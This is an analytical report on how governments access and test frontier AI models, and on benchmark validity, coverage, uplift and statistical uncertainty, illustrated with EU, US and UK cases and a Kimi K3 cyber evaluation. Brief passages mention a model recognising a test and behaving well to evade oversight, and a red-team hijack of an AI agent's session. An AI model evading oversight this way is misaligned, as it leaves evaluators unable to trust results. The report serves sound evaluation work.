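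On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Sources disagree on whether the Commission's power to evaluate models extends to unreleased ones. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), suggests otherwise. It notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and that a provider's duties depend on placing a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape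 during testing.

The definition seems to favour the narrower reading, at least for a model that its developer never meant to release. However, Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission issue an urgent order that keeps a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. This might mean the Commission can act before release, but it could also use such an order against a model already on sale. If the narrower reading is right, the EU can compel access only after release, when it is too late for early warning.

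### The American request to test first

UK AISI has no power like the Commission's. On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan's summary of their report, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), traces the request to the national cyber director's office. Politico also quoted a senior official, who explained that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

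A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The US government gave no on-the-record explanation. The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access. The company had announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

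The White House then reversed course and again allowed American developers to give UK AISI early access to their models, the Telegraph reported on 11 October (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The British government was by then preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). It is unclear whether UK AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

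The American reasoning was defensible, since if a model can find weaknesses in software, it makes sense to repair the most important software before more people get the model. But UK AISI can presumably keep what it learns confidential, and it had been testing models jointly with its American counterpart since 2024. Testing one after the other also takes longer than testing side by side, and if the release date doesn't move, the second government has less time to test. The two newspaper reports were seventeen days apart, which is more than half of the longest test window in the American framework.

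### Which version gets tested, and when

A result describes the version that the testers had, which may not be the one that people end up using.

| Version tested | What the result describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, safeguards off | What the model is able to do | The developer may change the model before release |
| Unreleased, safeguards on | Roughly what customers will get | The safeguards may still be prototypes |
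| Released product | What customers and attackers can get now | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Downloaded weights | What anyone can do without safeguards | The weights are already public |

Suppose that a model can complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks but refuses 90% of the requests, whatever their difficulty. Testers who have only the public version will see:

measured success = ability × (1 − refusal rate) = 60% × 10% = 6%

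In an invented example, a model that can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses nearly all of them could score lower than a much weaker model that can complete 10% and never refuses. The weaker model would look more dangerous until somebody published a prompt that got past the stronger model's refusals. A legal classification based on capability should therefore use test results from the version without safeguards. A hospital also needs results for the version its patients will use, ideally with the vendor's own filter in place.

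Testing before release gives a developer time to fix what the testers find, but testing a closed model after release is still useful. When CAISI attacked the released ChatGPT Agent, it found a way to take over the computer session the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

The length of the test window is mostly secret or unsettled. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) cites the only public figure, the American framework's maximum of 30 days. If a developer replaces the model on day 20 of a 30-day window, the testers have ten days with the new version, and their earlier results apply to it only if they can show that the change made no difference to them.

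The developer of a closed model can update it without changing its name, so a hospital's chatbot might answer differently a month after a test even though the hospital has changed nothing. If the developer has retired the old version, nobody can rerun the test on it to find out why. NIST's agreements cover work after release, but NIST hasn't said in its announcements whether developers have to report updates.

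UK AISI's work with OpenAI suggests a partial answer, which is to keep testing across launches. The testers began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. They tested again as OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. A small testing body could probably do this with only a few developers.

### Whether voluntary access gives developers too much influence

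The main objection to voluntary access is that it biases which models are tested. A developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to decline. Suppose there are ten leading models and three have a serious flaw. If the developers of two flawed models decline and everyone else agrees, the testing body examines eight models and finds the flaw in one. Its estimate of the rate would be 12.5% instead of 30%.

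Developers that take part may also have leverage over the testing body. If it depends on a company for access to the next model, it has a reason to accept a short testing window, soften its wording or leave a result unpublished. There is no public evidence that CAISI or UK AISI has done this. The small number of published American reports could be due to such leverage or to ordinary secrecy about dangerous capabilities.

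In the United States, though, the government has held much of the leverage in 2026. Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, and the company agreed, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". By July, CNBC's sources said companies needed official approval for their early-access partners, while the White House still called the arrangement voluntary, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

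An American company therefore risks much less by refusing UK AISI than by refusing CAISI, and a Chinese developer has little reason to fear either. So the bias from voluntary access depends a lot on which government is asking. Government pressure also creates a problem, since a centre close to the White House may find it harder to publish an unwelcome result. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

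Six large companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Contracts may give these auditors good access, but developers will probably keep their leverage because auditors may want to be hired again.

The record so far is the best reply to these objections. Voluntary agreements have given governments unreleased models and versions with the safeguards off, whereas the EU's compulsory powers have, as far as outsiders can tell, produced only answers to written questions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the American agreements began nearly two years earlier. As written, Article 2 provides for access at least as deep as any OpenAI has described. But OpenAI also built custom test configurations for UK AISI and met its staff every week, and that kind of help is hard to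 compel.

Voluntary agreements currently look better than compulsion for early warning, particularly while it is unclear whether EU law covers unreleased models. Compulsion is more useful when a developer refuses access or when the result may lead to a penalty. It may also improve what companies offer voluntarily, since they know the AI Office can demand more if their first answer is inadequate.

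A testing body without such powers can at least publish which models it asked for and did not receive. De Zoete's acknowledgement about Mythos 5.1 came close to this. It contained nothing about what the model could do, but it gave other governments and buyers a reason not to assume that UK AISI had checked the model.

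## What must a benchmark measure to support a regulatory decision?

Once testers have access to a model, they need tests whose results bear on the decision an official has to make. A benchmark score is only a tally of the tasks a model completed. Getting from that tally to a decision, such as ordering a provider to add safeguards, takes several steps of reasoning, and a mistake at any step can make an accurate score irrelevant.

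### From a legal duty to a decision

Suppose that the EU AI Office wants to know whether a model materially helps a novice carry out a cyber-attack. Its reasoning might run like this:

1. Legal duty: the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.
2. Risk: people with little training use the model to break into organisations' networks.
3. Ability: the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a network and guide a beginner through the work.
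4. Task: take over a simulated company network.
5. Score: the number of steps completed, out of 32.
6. Decision: whether the provider's safeguards are adequate.

The task and the score come from the British and American test of Kimi K3.

A benchmark must measure the risk that the rules describe. The EU's code of practice describes the cyber risk as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. A model that helps a beginner break into a dentist's booking system doesn't obviously fit that description. The EU's AI Office would have to argue that the model could help thousands of beginners, or that one beginner could use it against a hospital.

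The ability a benchmark measures may leave out the hardest part of an attack. The Kimi K3 result suggests what the model could do once somebody has given it initial access to a network, but a novice might never get that far. Attackers also have to pick a victim, avoid the police and turn stolen data into money. If novices usually fail at one of these steps, a model that excels at the others won't help them much.

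The task may also poorly represent the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A multiple-choice question about network security mostly tests whether a model knows the terms. The simulated network was much closer to real hacking but had no active defenders. Neither task involves a novice, so a high score on either doesn't show that the model can explain its work to one.

Testers then have to choose which score to report. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps makes it look like a model that gets halfway. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then over *n* attempts:

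chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A 10% success rate for misuse can be alarming, because an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that the attempts are independent and nobody stops the attacker after the first failure. The hospital with the chatbot needs every answer to be safe, so even a 99% safety rate can be poor for medical advice. At that rate, the chance that 100 patients all get a safe answer is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

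Researchers at Princeton University told NIST in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. They had tested 14 models, running each task five times. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how bad the failures are or whether they are predictable. If the hospital's chatbot always gets children's doses wrong, the vendor can block those questions, but it has no specific questions to block if the chatbot makes the same number of mistakes at random.

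Finally, somebody has to decide what the score justifies. EU law sets no maximum score. Under the code, providers define their own risk tiers by what a model can do, add a safety margin and decide whether the risk is acceptable. A provider doesn't break the law just because its model completes a simulated attack. The AI Office would mostly use such a result to argue that the provider had underestimated the model's capabilities or set its tiers too leniently.

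In the United States, a score can lead more directly to a designation as a covered frontier model, but outsiders can't check the reasoning because the benchmark is classified.

### Validity and coverage

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability or risk it is meant to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the ability precisely before they choose a benchmark, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the ability's components separately. Otherwise a model could fail a hacking task because it got the required answer format wrong, and testers would wrongly record it as poor at hacking.

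The Network also asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark directly measures the ability they care about, is conceptually related to it, or predicts a real outcome. The test on the simulated network directly measures some hacking skills, while a security quiz is conceptually related to them. An official who claims that a high quiz score predicts more attacks needs evidence about attacks, which hardly anyone has.

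Automatic marking can change what a test measures. The Network warns that it favours abilities that software can easily score. Software can check whether a model retrieved a hidden file, but it has more trouble judging whether the model patiently talked a confused beginner through the steps. A team that automates its cyber tests may therefore stop measuring how much a model helps novices, without having decided to.

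A test can have good construct validity and still lack external validity, because its result may not hold under real conditions of use. For example, taking over a simulated network requires hacking skill, but a company with a security team might notice the intruder at step 3.

Coverage is how much of the risk the tests address together, and the amount an official needs depends on the conclusion they want to support. One valid test can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but testers must try every serious route to the harm to show that it isn't. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results from its AI Technology Evaluation because the first version has only a few datasets and tasks.

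Coverage matters particularly for one exemption in the EU code. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one for a given risk, and skip the outside evaluation of that risk, if three conditions hold. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, it must not raise materially different risk scenarios, and the provider must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. If the benchmarks don't test an ability, a new model can be better at it and still meet the first condition.

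A benchmark also needs tasks of the right difficulty. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a single task separates leading models:

discriminating power = φ(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the task's difficulty, *c* is the ability of leading models, and *φ* is a function that peaks when the two are equal. Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard don't separate the models, because all of them pass or all of them fail. The last term, *z*, is how well developers or models can already predict the task.

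Their formula is for ranking leading models. To classify a model, a regulator instead needs tasks close in difficulty to the legal threshold. If that threshold is fixed, a benchmark that all the leading models have saturated may still work well for sorting the models below them. The EU's threshold moves because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a benchmark for it has to get harder as those models improve.

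### What the official guidance asks for

On 30 January 2026 the US testing centre, then called CAISI, released a first draft of its guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* set a 31 March deadline for comments. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version since, and the Network's July guide still links to the draft.

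NIST wrote the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results, including how to qualify claims. NIST acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and said these benchmarks were most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

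The Network built its own guide on this draft. It covers existing automated tests of models and leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and most of what is specific to agents. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so an official who follows every step still has to work out whether the score is high enough to act on.

The safety chapter of the EU code is more demanding. Appendix 3 requires providers that sign the code to show three things about their evaluations of systemic risk:

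- internal validity, for example through large enough samples, repeated runs and checks that test questions were not in the training data
- external validity, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world
- reproducibility, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Providers must also try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the relevant attackers would, and must generally also have qualified outsiders run evaluations. The code suggests that 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations, so the American framework's maximum of 30 days would leave almost no extra time.

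The external validity requirement is weaker than it sounds. A provider can support its case by recording that its simulated network had no defenders, which is useful but doesn't show how the model would perform against them. The code is also voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's standards apply to providers' tests, not to the AI Office's own. Still, if the office tried to penalise a provider using evidence that fell short of those standards, the provider's lawyers would surely point out the shortfall.

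### How well popular benchmarks cover the EU's risks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured the coverage of six benchmarks:

- MMLU, exam questions from 57 subjects (115,700 questions)
- BBQ, a test of social bias (58,492)
- CommonsenseQA (10,962)
- Big Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks (6,511)
- Humanity's Last Exam, very difficult questions written by experts (2,500)
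- TruthfulQA, questions that tempt a model to repeat falsehoods (790).

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, labeled all 194,955 questions using 22 categories from the EU code. Thirteen are capabilities (things a model can do), and nine are propensities (things it tends to do).

| Category | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
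| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing images, audio and other media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 | 0.8% |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | 0.15% |
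| Using tools and computers | 191 | 0.14% |
| Learning new tasks | 169 | 0.13% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Power-seeking | 15 | 0.10% |
| Self-reasoning | 11 | 0.23% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| AI research and development | 0 | 0% |
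| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The last column averages the percentages from the six benchmarks, so that MMLU doesn't outweigh the rest. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one question can have several labels.

The researchers then grouped the categories under the four systemic risks that every signatory of the code must assess. The code doesn't specify this grouping, so they relied on their own judgement.

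| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 |

The last column counts only questions about manipulation, CBRN capabilities, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control. For loss of control, it includes only questions about the three abilities that Prandi and colleagues consider central to it: evading oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research.

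The 88.2% figure is misleading. It includes all the hallucination questions, most of which are ordinary exam questions from MMLU that the labelling model put in that category because a wrong answer is a false statement. Getting a geology question wrong isn't manipulation. The figure also counts some questions twice, because it is the sum of the categories and some questions have several labels. Only 0.3% of the questions are labelled as manipulation itself.

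The loss-of-control figure has a similar problem. Of its 844 questions, 813 are labelled "misalignment", and Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories. A high score on them therefore doesn't show that a model would accept being switched off.

### Can the labels be trusted?

To check the labels, human experts classified a sample of 597 questions. Gemini's agreement with them, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect. This is good overall but is weak evidence about the rare categories. If only 31 of 194,955 questions concern offensive cyber capabilities, the sample would contain about 0.1 of them on average, so the experts had little chance to see whether Gemini recognised such questions.

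Some labels look wrong. Gemini classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, but the exam consists of hard academic questions, many of them in mathematics. Those 1,852 questions make up more than half of the CBRN total.

The figure of 115,700 questions for MMLU is also odd. Its creators reported about 15,900 exam questions, and the public dataset reaches 115,700 only with roughly 100,000 auxiliary training questions, which developers don't use for scoring. Including them inflates the hallucination count but doesn't explain why other categories are empty.

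The choice of benchmarks matters more. The researchers wanted to compare the code with what large developers disclose, and they left out coding tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety. But their survey lists SecureBio, a biosecurity test, and SWE-Bench, in which models repair real software, as benchmarks that both OpenAI and Anthropic used. The count of 17 CBRN questions is partly a result of leaving out the biosecurity test.

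Counting questions also undervalues long tasks. The 32-step network attack would add only one item to the corpus, but it provides far more evidence about whether a model can act on its own than the five questions on autonomy do.

Tests for some of the empty categories already existed. METR released RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at machine-learning research, and UK AISI published RepliBench, a set of self-replication tasks, in April 2025. Governments have since added more for cyber and chemical risks. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made in partnership with CAISSI to help agencies assess chemical risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

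Evading oversight will probably remain the hardest of these abilities to test. A model that is good at it might recognise the test and behave well, so a low score could mean either that the model can't evade oversight or that it did so during the test. Under the code, providers should minimise this kind of deception, but they may not succeed.

The study's conclusion therefore holds if it is narrowed to these six benchmarks. They can't support a decision about cyber-attacks, weapons or loss of control, whatever a model scores on them, but regulators may have other things they can use.

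### Why a capability score does not establish harm

Even a valid test of a dangerous ability leaves open whether the model makes harm more likely. A human uplift study addresses this by measuring a difference:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose that model A completes 80% of a set of hacking tasks on its own and model B completes 50%. Suppose also that researchers ask groups of novices to take over a practice network, and 9% succeed using a search engine, 12% with model A and 25% with model B. Model A has the higher score, but its uplift over the search engine is only 3 percentage points, compared with 16 for model B. Perhaps model A assumes knowledge that novices lack, or they can't tell when it has made a mistake.

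A capability score can also understate the danger. The agent in METR's 2023 demonstration got stuck setting up an email account, which a human accomplice would have done in a minute.

Whether an uplift of 3 percentage points in attackers' success rate is "material" depends on how many people attempt the attack and how much harm a success would do. Over 10,000 attempts, it means 300 more successful attacks, which a regulator could hardly ignore. If only two people a year attempt the attack, it means about one more success every 17 years, but even that could be too many if the weapon is a virus.

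The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. If the group can use last year's models, every new model may show only a small uplift. If four successive models each add 5 points, the total uplift is 20 points, but none of the four studies would show that total. A group without any AI would let regulators see the total as well as the latest increase, so it would make sense to include one where possible.

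Researchers can't ask volunteers to attack a real hospital or make a real pathogen, so they use practice networks and harmless stand-ins, which again raises the problem of external validity. Uplift studies may also become less informative as agents improve. If a model can carry out a whole attack after one instruction, the novice contributes little beyond that instruction, and a realistic agent evaluation measures the danger more directly.

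The EU code lists uplift studies as one possible method but does not require one for every risk. The Network refers evaluators to guidance from the research organisation RAND. Until NIST finalises its November draft, SP 2400-801, a testing body that runs an uplift study will have to show that its design is sound.

### Discrimination and other social harms

Most of this guidance concerns what models can do, and civil-society groups have objected that it neglects how models treat people. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil-rights organisation, applied NIST AI 800-2 in testing whether several language models steered homebuyers towards different houses depending on their race. It described what it learned in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups signed.

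The groups argued that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. A team that doesn't consider discrimination at that stage can follow all the rest of the guidance and still miss it. They asked NIST to recommend two tests for high-stakes uses such as housing, lending and healthcare. A test for disparate treatment checks whether a model answers differently when only a protected characteristic, such as race, changes. A test for disparate impact checks whether outcomes are worse for one group even when the model applies the same rule to everyone.

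The number of benchmark questions on a subject is a poor guide to whether anybody has tested for the harm that the law prohibits. *Bench-2-CoP* counted 56,249 questions on bias, the second most common category, but about 96% of them came from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a short passage is ambiguous. A model could do very well on BBQ and still show Black and white buyers with the same budget different neighbourhoods.

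NFHA also found that people had to read the raw answers to catch invented facts and faulty prompts that automatic scoring missed. This supports its request for human review and field tests alongside benchmarks.

NIST could reply that AI 800-2 is a general guide to method and leaves the choice of what to test to whoever runs the test. That is reasonable for a company comparing coding tools, but less convincing for a housing authority that has a legal duty not to discriminate and may take the guide as a complete list of what to check. In August 2026 NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The authority could use this method to design a test for racial steering, but only if its staff thought to test for it.

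The EU code has a similar gap. It requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights and lists discriminatory bias as a possible cause of risk. But discrimination isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so a provider could conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind and test it very little.

### When a benchmark is good enough

The minimum for each use of a result is roughly as follows:

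- To warn ministers, testers need at least one task that resembles a real step towards the harm, and a plain statement of which steps they didn't test.
- To help a buyer choose, the tasks should resemble the buyer's own work and users, and the scoring should separate dangerous mistakes from trivial ones.
- To classify a model, the benchmark needs plenty of tasks close in difficulty to the threshold, and officials should fix the threshold and scoring rule before they see the result.
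- To excuse a model from further testing, the tests have to cover every serious route to the harm, with a margin for abilities that the testers failed to draw out.
- To penalise a provider, the regulator needs a repeatable, realistic test that fits the legal duty, and also evidence of uplift if its case depends on the model having helped people do harm.

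## How certain is a benchmark score?

Even when a benchmark measures the right thing, its score is only an estimate. If the testers had written slightly different tasks, run the model again or let it work for longer, they would probably have got a different number. The difference hardly matters if a model scores 90% and the legal threshold is 50%, but it can decide how a model close to the threshold is classified.

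### Accuracy on these tasks and on tasks like them

Suppose a model solves 55 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark. An official might want to know how good it is at those 100 tasks, or at tasks of that kind in general. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Officials usually need generalized accuracy, because attackers won't restrict themselves to the tasks in a benchmark.

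A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, which adds uncertainty to both measures. Generalized accuracy also depends on which tasks happened to go into the benchmark, and running the same tasks again doesn't reduce that uncertainty:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

If a model averages 55% over ten runs of each of 100 tasks, with a variance of 0.15 between tasks and 0.10 within them (invented figures), its benchmark accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 57%. (If testers repeated the evaluation many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.) For generalized accuracy, which includes the variance between tasks, the interval is about 47% to 63%. So the testers can be fairly sure that the model's average on these tasks is above 50%, but they can't be sure that it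 would solve most similar tasks.

Keller and colleagues tried several methods on results from 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its model beat a rival on this benchmark even if the rival were just as good at science questions.

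One of the methods, generalised linear mixed models, is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them:

log-odds of success = ability of the model − difficulty of the task

The method treats the difficulties of the benchmark's tasks as a sample from those of a wider range of possible tasks. It uses the results of all 22 models together, so it can distinguish a hard task from one on which a single model was unlucky. On GPQA-Diamond, it produced about the same scores as simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.

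It also separates the two kinds of variation. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about whether an argument was logically valid. The models tended to get the same table questions right or wrong every time, while their results on the logic questions depended more on the run. A buyer could work around the failures on tables, as with the chatbot that always gets children's doses wrong.

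These models rest on assumptions, above all that the tasks resemble a random sample of the wider set, but benchmark designers don't draw tasks at random from all possible cyber-attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that a narrower interval means less error for tasks like those in the benchmark, but doesn't show whether the result applies to other kinds of task or to real use.

### Which side should bear the doubt

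If the testers run each of the 100 tasks only once, the interval is:

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.45 to 0.65

A score of 55% therefore doesn't show whether the model is above a 50% threshold. The testers would need the same score on about 380 tasks for the whole interval to be above 50%, and many official tests are much smaller.

Officials need a rule for such scores. The table gives the consequences of three possible rules for a 100-task benchmark with a 50% threshold.

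| Classify the model if | Chance of classifying a model with a true rate of 55% | Chance of classifying a model with a true rate of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| the whole interval is above 50% (60 or more tasks solved) | 18% | under 1% |
| the score is above 50% (51 or more) | 82% | 13% |
| any part of the interval reaches 50% (41 or more) | over 99% | 82% |

Under the first rule, uncertainty counts in the developer's favour, and the regulator misses about four in five models that are slightly over the threshold. Under the last, it counts in the regulator's favour, and the regulator classifies about four in five models that are slightly under the threshold.

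The first rule suits penalties, since a company shouldn't pay a fine because of an unlucky draw of tasks. The last suits exemptions from further testing, where the developer is asking officials to rely on the absence of a danger. Choosing a rule for classification is harder. Under EU law, uncertainty counts against the provider if the model is above the compute threshold and against the Commission if it is below.

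Developers have a reason to help pay for larger tests if uncertain scores count against them, whereas they gain from small, noisy tests if the regulator has to give them the benefit of the doubt. This is a good argument for counting uncertain scores against large developers. But a small company may not be able to afford hundreds of extra tasks, and supervisors waste time when a category is full of models that don't belong in it.

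When a score's interval straddles the threshold, it is often better to keep testing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a UK AISI tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the score estimates. Testers have to set the stopping rule beforehand, because otherwise they could stop as soon as the score reached the side of the threshold they preferred.

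The tool requires more data when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for. If a model fails all *n* attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 failures in a row.

### One success in ten

The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 had two main parts. In the first, the model tried to exploit 41 recent software flaws in ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can take over the target, while the leading models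 did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second part was the simulated company network of about 20 machines, where each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two most reliable models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

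One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2% to 40%. This range is a Wilson interval, used because the simpler formula above gives a negative lower limit when successes are rare. The more cautious "exact" method gives about 0.3% to 45%. A model with a true success rate of 40% would succeed once or not at all in about 5% of ten-attempt tests.

Defenders would plan differently for each end of that range. At a 2% success rate, an attacker would need 50 attempts on average to succeed once, compared with two or three at 40%, so a company would have many more chances to notice the attack.

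The comparisons between models are more certain than the rate itself. If Kimi K3 were as good as the model that succeeded seven times, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. For the model that succeeded six times, the chance is about 6%. The step counts and ExploitBench results agree, so the conclusion that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models looks safe. Its lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is less certain. If the scores were simple pass rates on 41 tasks, the interval around Kimi K3's 32% would run from about 20% to 47%, which includes GLM-5.2's 24%. This is only a rough guide, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress and both models faced the same flaws.

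UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary and listed several limits:

- They used a small set of benchmarks, and the way Kimi K3 was available to them restricted which tests they could run.
- Their estimate of its overall cyber ability had a wider interval than those of other models because it came from ExploitBench alone.
- Besides lacking defenders, the simulated network contained a deliberate route for the attack and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms.
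- They tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards off, so the comparison doesn't describe the versions available to the public.

More attempts would have narrowed the range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of an attempt on this network at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for two of Anthropic's models. Making 140 attempts would therefore cost roughly $6,000 to $12,000, and would measure a 10% success rate to within about 5 percentage points. But the testers published only a week after the model's release, so time may have limited them more than money.

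The ten runs measure how much the model's performance varies on one very long task, but even a thousand runs on this network wouldn't show how much its success would vary from one company's network to another's. For a similar reason, UK AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence for comparing models than its larger set of short tasks. It also can't always tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

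### How much effort the testers make

A confidence interval covers random variation but not the possibility that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, which would shift every run's score in the same direction.

The token budget, which limits how much text a model can process in an attempt, has become one of the most important settings. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported an experiment run with the security firm Irregular. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

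UK AISI suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget added the same amount, the gain would be about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, and the model would reach 20% at around 14 million tokens. Whether it crossed a legal threshold of 20% would therefore depend on the token budget, which officials would also need to specify.

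AISI's *More compute, more capability* found the same pattern outside cybersecurity. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved software engineering performance by about 25%. No model that UK AISI tested could complete the 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the testers had stopped at 10 million, every model would have scored zero out of ten, and Kimi K3 would have looked as good as its American rivals on that measure.

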